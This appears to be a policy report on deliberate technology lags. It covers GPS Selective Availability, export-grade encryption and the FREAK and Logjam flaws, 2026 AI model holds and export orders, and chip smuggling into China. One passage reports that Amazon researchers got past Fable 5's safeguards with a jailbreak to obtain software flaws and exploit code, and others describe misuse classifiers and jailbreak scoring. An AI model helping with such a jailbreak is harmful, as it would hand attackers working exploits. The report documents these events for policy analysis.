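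To apply a cap, officials would have to estimate China's whole stock of chips, including those smuggled in and those its companies rent abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence applications could give officials some of the figures they need for this estimate.

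## Giving civilians a weaker version: satellite navigation and encryption

Companies made the weaker fighters and chips only for foreign buyers. The US government's limits on satellite navigation, encryption and the sharpness of commercial satellite images also affected ordinary users, including Americans. The navigation lag ended in a single night in May 2000. The government relaxed the encryption limits the same year, but weak encryption built to satisfy them still endangered web users in 2015.

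### An error added on purpose

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that broadcast the time. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to work out its distance from that satellite, and several distances to calculate its position. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny clock error can make a receiver show the wrong street. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate by slightly varying the satellites' clocks. Military receivers held keys that let them remove the error.

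According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a civilian receiver was accurate to within 100 metres 95 percent of the time with the error on, compared with about 21 metres for a military one. The council put civilian accuracy without the error at around 30 metres, though then-recent tests had achieved 5 to 10 metres. Car navigation needed accuracy of 5 to 20 metres, so the civilian signal alone was not enough.

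A reference station on the ground could remove most of the error that Selective Availability added to civilian GPS. Its operators know its exact position, so it can compare the distances measured from the satellite signals with the true distances. It then broadcasts the differences, and receivers in the area correct their own measurements. This method, called differential GPS, worked because a false satellite clock caused nearly the same error at the station and at nearby receivers.

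Two US agencies were building such networks themselves. The Coast Guard had one for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration planned one for aircraft with 24 reference stations. Both would give civilians better accuracy than GPS alone would have given with the error switched off. The government was therefore paying both to add the error and to remove it. The error also made the aviation network more expensive, because corrections had to keep up with the changing satellite clocks. The National Research Council calculated that, without the error, a clock correction would have stayed accurate to 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes.

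The Pentagon argued that enemies were more likely to use the plain civilian signal because it took less effort, and that US forces could jam or destroy local differential GPS stations. The council replied that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also operate a reference station and make it hard to find. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, also broadcast an undegraded signal, about as accurate as civilian GPS would be without the added error. The council did not show that any enemy was already using differential GPS, so the Pentagon may have been right about the near term. But a capable enemy could avoid the lag entirely, even though it still applied in full to civilians with cheap receivers, such as hikers.

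### Off in one night

The council recommended switching the error off immediately, keeping the option to restore it for three years, and then removing it permanently. To deny GPS to an enemy, US forces would jam the civilian signal where they were fighting, which would also block differential corrections. An enemy could do serious damage even with 100-metre accuracy, so the council saw little sense in leaving it the degraded signal.

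The main obstacle was that American military receivers had trouble finding their own encrypted signal when the civilian one was jammed. The lag had in effect compensated for this weakness. The council said the technology to fix the receivers existed and that troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

In the *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, Congress barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after May 1, 1996, unless it submitted a plan that included ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996 President Clinton promised to end the practice by 2006, with yearly reviews from 2000. He ended it in 2000, the first year of reviews. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that, according to threat assessments, ending it would have minimal impact on national security, and that the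 United States had shown it could deny the signal regionally instead.

The change took effect on every satellite at once, a few minutes after midnight Eastern time, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a government page, predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reported an error of 2.8 metres in the first few hours, though from a single receiver. Users didn't need new devices, because the error had been in the signal.

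The government kept the ability to bring the error back. In 2007 an advisory board warned that plans to build this feature into the next generation of satellites made other countries distrust GPS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. That September the government decided to buy the satellites without it, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

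### A limit on the length of keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the method has no shortcuts, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which on average means half of them:

average time = 2ⁿ⁻¹ / keys tested per second.

Each extra bit doubles the work, so going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The table applies the formula to two real searches from the 1990s, assuming the same equipment could test keys of any length at the same speed.

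| Key length | Possible keys | Average time at 100 billion keys an hour (250 idle computers, 1997) | Average time at 88 billion keys a second (purpose-built machine, 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5.5 hours | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 41 years | 4.7 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²³ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

Until 1983 every American company that exported encryption needed an individual licence from the State Department, which treated encryption as a munition. In 1992 the government and software companies agreed on an easier export route for mass-market programs with keys of no more than 40 bits. A separate limit of 512 bits applied to the public-key methods that two computers use to agree on a secret key. Public-key methods need much longer keys for the same protection because there are faster ways to break them than trying every key. Banks could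 get stronger products for financial transactions, and American firms could usually get them for their own offices abroad.

These controls created a lag, and were intended to. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that one of their main purposes was "to delay the spread of strong cryptographic capabilities". Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to much foreign communication, but wanted to postpone the loss.

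But weaker encryption did not save money. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key took little more computing than with a 40-bit one. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems that had to keep data secret for 20 years.

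### Breaking the exportable keys

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney challenged others to read a message protected by a 40-bit key. According to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, two groups succeeded independently, one of them in eight days. That August, about 200 volunteers solved a second challenge in 32 hours. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, decrypted the message "This is why you should use a longer key" (Goldberg 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*) in three and a half hours, using about 250 idle university computers.

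Keys of 56 bits, the length used by the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), lasted only a little longer. In 1997, thousands of computers linked over the internet found one after what Clayton estimates was about three months. In July 1998, the digital rights group EFF found another in 56 hours with a single machine that cost less than $250,000. EFF was somewhat lucky, since the machine had to search only a quarter of the possible keys.

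These results cast doubt on both the 40-bit limit and the 56-bit limit proposed to replace it. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the limit from time to time. It reasoned that a single workstation could break a 40-bit key in about a week and would need 65,536 times as long for a 56-bit key. That is about 1,250 years. The council expected that a major, well-funded effort could break DES, but a small non-profit group was able to do it. The council had extrapolated from ordinary computers, which are much slower at this task than a machine built only for it. Blaze and colleagues had included such machines in their estimates, and had called 56 bits "increasingly inadequate" in January 1996.

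The council's broader argument has held up better. It expected strong encryption to spread whatever the government did, and wanted to relax the controls gradually to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. It argued that if American products stayed too weak, foreign customers would turn to foreign suppliers and Washington would lose what influence it had. The controls had also made strong products harder to get inside the United States, because companies selling worldwide had good reason to make only one version, and programs used to communicate with foreigners had to work with their weaker keys.

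An outdated limit on key length, unlike one on computer speed, lets companies keep selling their products, but those products protect users less every year. Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and each doubling cancels out one bit of key length. A 40-bit limit was already unsafe in 1992, and it would have had to rise to about 45 bits by 2000 just to remain equally expensive to break.

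At first, officials relaxed the limit in exchange for access to keys. In 1995 they proposed allowing 64-bit keys if an approved party held a copy, and rules issued in 1996 allowed keys of any length if they could be recovered. In 2000 the Commerce Department loosened the rules for mass-market and open-source software generally, according to the timeline in *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

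### Weak modes left in the world's software

By then the limits had shaped the standards that protect web traffic. Browsers and web servers must agree on a method of encryption before they exchange anything private. Engineers in the 1990s included weak "export-grade" options so that American software could communicate legally with software abroad. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) shows that these options were still in the version standardised in 1999. After the law changed, strong encryption became normal, but many server operators never turned off the weak options.

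In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker positioned between a browser and a server force the connection to use export-grade encryption. The attacker could then break the short key and read or alter the traffic. Bugs in several browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer, made them accept the weak encryption when they should have rejected it. Logjam, announced that May, had a similar effect through a flaw in the TLS standard itself.

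Advances in computing had meanwhile made the attack cheap. In 1999 researchers needed 292 computers and more than seven months to break a 512-bit key of the kind involved in FREAK. In 2015 breaking one cost around $100, and researchers demonstrated this on the key protecting the National Security Agency's own website, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). For Logjam, most of the vulnerable servers shared the same few numbers, so after a week of preparation an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each.

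Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers exposed to FREAK. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did the same kind of scan for Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019). The table gives the share of secure web servers at risk.

| Group of servers | FREAK, at announcement | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
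| Those at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | no figure |

These figures measure exposure rather than successful attacks. An attacker also had to get between the victim and the server, which Virus Bulletin thought made FREAK better suited to government spies than to ordinary criminals. But FREAK also exposed Americans, whom the export limits were supposed to protect. A week after the announcement, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted the weak option.

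The rapid fall among servers with trusted certificates suggests that most operators could have fixed the problem years earlier, but hardly anyone had looked. Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that the team was initially surprised because it had assumed nobody still supported export-grade encryption. Popular sites were slower to change. In March 2016, researchers announced a third flaw tied to the old export rules, which affected a quarter of these sites.

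Adrian and colleagues concluded that engineers should never deliberately weaken encryption. The 1990s limits were meant to produce keys that only the National Security Agency could break, but that advantage depended on everyone else's computers staying slow. By 2015, anyone could break such a key for $100.

### Withheld access and weakened models

The two cases ended differently because the weakness was in different places. The Pentagon controlled every GPS satellite, so it could correct the signal for everyone at once. The weak encryption was in millions of copies of software that belonged to other people, and changing the law did not remove it.

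An AI lag that withholds access resembles Selective Availability. A company that runs its best model only on its own servers can open the model to everyone on the day the lag ends, and no weaker product has to remain in use. The company can also later withdraw access, which gives customers the same reason for distrust that the GPS advisory board described.

A weakened model can resemble either satellite navigation or encryption, depending on who holds the copies. A company that serves a restricted version from its own servers can replace it overnight. If it publishes the weights of a weakened model, or builds one into cars and medical devices, the model will remain in use for as long as people keep their copies or devices, as happened with export-grade encryption. A lag rule that allows such releases should require the maker to set a date for ending support and to record where the weak version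 went.

The comparison with encryption is limited because a weaker model does not necessarily endanger its user. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses is just less useful to a virologist. The risk is closer to FREAK when the missing ability protects people. If a developer makes a model worse at finding software flaws to keep that ability from attackers, programmers who check their code with the model will miss flaws that the full version would have caught, and the code may stay in service for decades. Running the model on a company's server does not prevent this, because customers keep the code. A government planning a lag on hacking ability should therefore either give programmers another way to check their code or have them check it again with the stronger model once the lag ends.

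## Holding AI models back from the public and from foreigners

An AI developer can hold back a model by not releasing it. A government has to persuade or compel the developer to hold it back, and in June 2026 the US government did both.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version with 124 million weights. OpenAI feared that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

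In August, three months before OpenAI released the original, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The natural lag was therefore about six months, and the last three months of OpenAI's delay held back hardly anyone. OpenAI had not set a release date in February, so the hold was open-ended and happened to last nine months. Releasing the model in stages still made some sense, because the company could stop if it saw misuse but could not recall weights it had already published.

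### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, because a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws could help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the access programme, which included eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic never published the model's weights, and participants used it through Anthropic's API or one of three large cloud services. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in free use.

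On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it also said it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the best hacking tools to defend themselves. With about 200 members, Glasswing reached roughly one in a thousand of them at most.

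Anthropic did not set a date for general release. It first wanted safeguards that reliably prevented misuse, but said on June 2 that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By that forecast, holding the model back could keep such abilities scarce for about a year at most.

A week later, on June 9, the company released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as its first model of this class for the general public. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus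 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

This design applies the lag to particular skills. The public waited about two months to use a Mythos-class model for writing ordinary software or analysing documents. For hacking, the public stayed one or more models behind, with no date set for catching up.

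### A head start for the government

On the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

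Trusted partners could therefore be up to 30 days behind the government, though a developer could agree to a shorter lag. The order does not set how far the public lags behind the trusted partners, so the public could wait another week or another year. Because the tests are classified, customers also cannot check whether a delayed model crossed the threshold.

Trump's order specifically ruled out using this arrangement as authority to require a licence for releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

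### The order of June 12

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

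At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including foreigners on its own staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. The table shows who could use them in the following weeks.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
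| June 9 | the public | selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | no customers | no customers |
| June 26 | no customers | US organisations approved by the government |
| July 1 | the public | approved US organisations, with talks under way about the rest of Glasswing |

The June 26 exemption covered the approved organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30, he lifted the licence requirement entirely, after it had been in force for 18 days. Other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign, still lacked access to Mythos 5 after that, and Anthropic was working with the government to restore it.

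Anthropic made several concessions to get the order lifted. It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported that Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

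The order was an open-ended hold, with no end date and no published safety standard for Anthropic to meet. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies for those it finds. In this case, a smaller remedy was available in principle, because Anthropic could have blocked the reported technique and left the models running.

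Whether the order was justified depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, foreigners who lost Fable 5 could still do everything described in Amazon's report using other models. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. But Commerce lifted the controls after the company blocked this one technique and promised closer cooperation, which suggests the problem was more likely narrow than grave.

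Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. Its draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Officials could use such a score to decide when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. But an outside body would have to do the scoring, because a developer has an incentive to give jailbreaks of its own model low scores.

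### How an "is informed" letter works

Commerce can normally control a new product by proposing a rule, taking public comments and adding the product to a list that applies to every exporter, but this takes time. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, and the government doesn't publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese companies.

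The letter to Anthropic used the same tool much more broadly. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the licence requirement covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident. The second ground is a poor reason to cut off a hospital in Toronto, even if it might justify cutting off users in Beijing or Moscow. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

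### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone abroad sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model runs on a server and only the answer goes back. The Commerce Department could treat the model's weights, its answers or the use of the model as the export, and its choice would determine which people the rules cover.

The weights are the easiest part of a model to defend as controlled technology, because they are the technology itself. The government briefly controlled them under the January 2025 rule that the Trump administration later dropped. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would apply only to the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

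A model's answers do reach the customer, and export law covers information "required" to develop, produce or use a controlled product. A working plan for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers, which Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to do, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if those classifiers don't work. Lutnick also did not name any controlled product that the answers would help someone make, and his letter covered the models as a whole.

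Treating use itself as an export would cover every foreign customer, but this position is the hardest to reconcile with earlier practice. The advisory opinions on remote software count against it, as does a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, because the technology has not been revealed. Fable 5 users do not see the model's weights or design.

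The best counterargument is distillation, because a rival that can use Fable 5 could gradually copy some of the technology from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. The comparison is strong for foreigners in the United States but weaker for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can require a licence. Even for those abroad, Commerce would have to explain why sending an answer is the same as sending the model.

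Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law when the dispute began. The customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, while the suit was pending, so a future order could raise the same questions.

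Other existing powers have problems too. Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but Congress barred the use of sanctions law against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could instead put models in a temporary category for new technologies on its control list. Mayer Brown suggests this would at least let the bureau publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know which models are restricted. For a lag meant to last, a new statute would be safer than any of these. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the June order did not come from a transparent process set out in law.

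### Checking who is foreign

Anthropic cut off Americans because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a device is, but neither it nor a payment card shows whether the user is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visiting student. Many people also use the models through another company's software, so Anthropic may know which company pays but not who the user is.

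Even an accurate check would let many foreigners through at this scale. If a model had 100 million foreign users and the check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 100,000 foreigners would still be using the model without a licence, and each could put the developer in breach of the order. The check would also wrongly reject some Americans, and every American would have to prove their status to keep using the model. Anthropic had only hours to comply and no such system, so it chose the only option certain to satisfy the order.

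The June 26 exemption worked because Lutnick stopped asking about individuals and instead approved organisations by name, including their foreign employees. A company can check a list of organisations in an afternoon, but it would need months to prepare to check millions of passports. A list is practical for a product with a few hundred business customers, as Mythos 5 had, but would not work for one sold to the public.

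Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls on users' nationality. If the government wants to be able to impose a lag on foreigners alone, it should tell developers in advance which documents count as proof of nationality, whether companies that resell access must check their own users, and how long they have to comply. Otherwise any lag aimed at foreigners will also apply to the domestic public, as it did in June.

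### Delay at the government's request

The government also delayed a model without using any legal power. On June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI said it had postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. According to Mayer Brown, the company had shown the government what the model could do, then gave access only to a few trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Access expanded one customer at a time, and the delay affected the American public as well as foreigners.

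OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely "in the coming weeks". That forecast did not bind the government, so the preview was an open-ended hold, though both sides expected it to be brief. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that such government reviews were not sustainable. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had good reason to agree, because Anthropic had lost two products overnight two weeks earlier after an argument over a similar request.

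A delay by request is easy to start and avoids the legal dispute over exports, but it leaves outsiders little to examine. The customer who sued over Fable 5 could challenge a specific letter and the laws it cited, while a company kept out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no comparable order to contest.

Trump's executive order also gave the Treasury until early July to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI developers, operators of critical infrastructure, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. It could do this work while models are held back. Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic agreed to join. The clearinghouse doesn't hold back models itself, but its records of unrepaired flaws could help officials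 decide how long a hold on hacking ability should last. Neither the June 12 order nor the GPT-5.6 preview specified a length.

In September, the US government asked that American testers see new models before Britain's AISI. British testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, in the same weeks as the US government. Putting the Americans first creates a lag for a close ally's safety testers, whose length depends on how quickly the Americans finish. If the Americans took the full 30 days that the June order envisages, and the developer did not postpone its launch, British testers would have 30 fewer days to find problems.

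### Anthropic's delays in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed several parts of its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether but argues that the industry must slow down enough to make it safe. Press reports confused the delays. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) correctly reported a six-week delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead reported a six-week delay in a model's release, although it quotes Amodei's separate statement about releases. The table lists the different delays.

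| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | at least six weeks, from November to January | everyone, including Anthropic |
| General release of new frontier models | until its misuse classifiers are good enough | the public |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | no length given | Anthropic's staff |
| Use of each newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic's researchers |

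Only the delay to general release imposes a lag on the public, and it has no set end date. Anthropic found that its classifiers did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models, and it has not said when they will. During the delay, the gap between internal and public access can grow, because staff may use models that customers cannot. Limiting internal use helps keep that gap small.

The delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is a pause because it slows the frontier itself. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's estimate that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, six weeks would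 use up about 12 to 23 percent of that lead. Better protection for the weights could justify losing that much, since a theft would erase the whole lead at once.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the pause changed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check the company's original schedule and publish what they find.

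The 14-day wait is the only one of these delays with a fixed length, and it applies to Anthropic alone. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company keeps that model out of research aimed at building better ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei considers the period an experiment and may lengthen it. The wait gives the company time to notice strange behaviour before a model helps design its successor, but it hardly slows the research.

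Amodei also wants Congress to slow the whole industry. He suggests limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, or blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds until safety improves to match. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Such a law would give the government the clear authority that Commerce lacked in June. The length of each hold would depend on how fast safety research progressed, and no one could predict when a hold would end unless officials published the safety standard.

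In early December, Anthropic's strongest released model was available in two forms. The public could use Fable 5.2, which had safeguards that limited its help with hacking and some biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 was the same model with fewer restrictions, offered to security teams and life scientists who passed a check of their identity and intended use. It cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April, so the vetting now kept out more people than the price did. Eight months after Anthropic first held these abilities back, it still had no date for releasing them to everyone else.

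## Finding the leaks

A lag ends early for anyone who gets the held-back model, or the means to build one as good, before the rule allows it. Chips, access to the model, its answers, its weights and the ideas behind it can all leak. Even if none do, another developer may release an equally capable model.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody records smuggled chips, so researchers estimate their number from court cases and press investigations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total calculating speed. By the end of 2025, public allegations covered almost 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. After allowing for false allegations and undetected cases, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to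 1.6 million.

The range is wide partly because two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though they specifically claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

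Epoch AI also had to guess how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed. It assumed that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of smuggled chips, which implies four smuggled chips for every one found. If they find only 10 percent, the ratio is ten to one. The assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

Smuggling can show up in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Another sign is a buyer with no obvious business. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes one such buyer, Megaspeed, which had no customers when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. It ended that year with $5.7 million in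 cash, then raised financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this the first time Huang had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them there. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire found the answers evasive, and the testimony did not narrow the estimates of how many chips had been smuggled.

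In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Much of the burden falls on honest companies in those countries. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues that such broad restrictions also push customers towards foreign suppliers. Burga would instead set looser limits for chips that can confirm their rough location by timing a signal to a nearby server. The method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China, and officials would receive an alert if a chip stopped responding. Someone would still have to investigate, but Burga describes the export control bureau as chronically underfunded and understaffed. Nvidia has its own software for detecting smuggling, but Huang (2026)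 conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them legally. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that rented chips were China's largest source of AI computing power.

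| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

ChinaTalk considers the rental figure the least certain. It also doubts that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because signals take time to travel to and from China. That objection is weak, because chips training a model exchange data mostly within their own data centre. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-east Asia.

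The earlier formula for the natural lag gives a rough idea of what these chips are worth in months. If a follower lost a share s of its computing power, its lag would grow by

added lag = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(r),

where r is how many times cheaper a given capability becomes each year. Smuggled chips make up 16 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Losing them would add about one month at r = 10 and two months at r = 3, or nearly three months using Epoch AI's higher estimate. Rented chips make up 36 percent, and losing them would add between two and five months. This assumes that China's leading developers would lose the same share as the country as a whole.

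The November rule also limits how much computing power foreign data centres can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is a total processing performance of 12 million across linked data centres, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Tencent's deal would exceed this limit 45 times over. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

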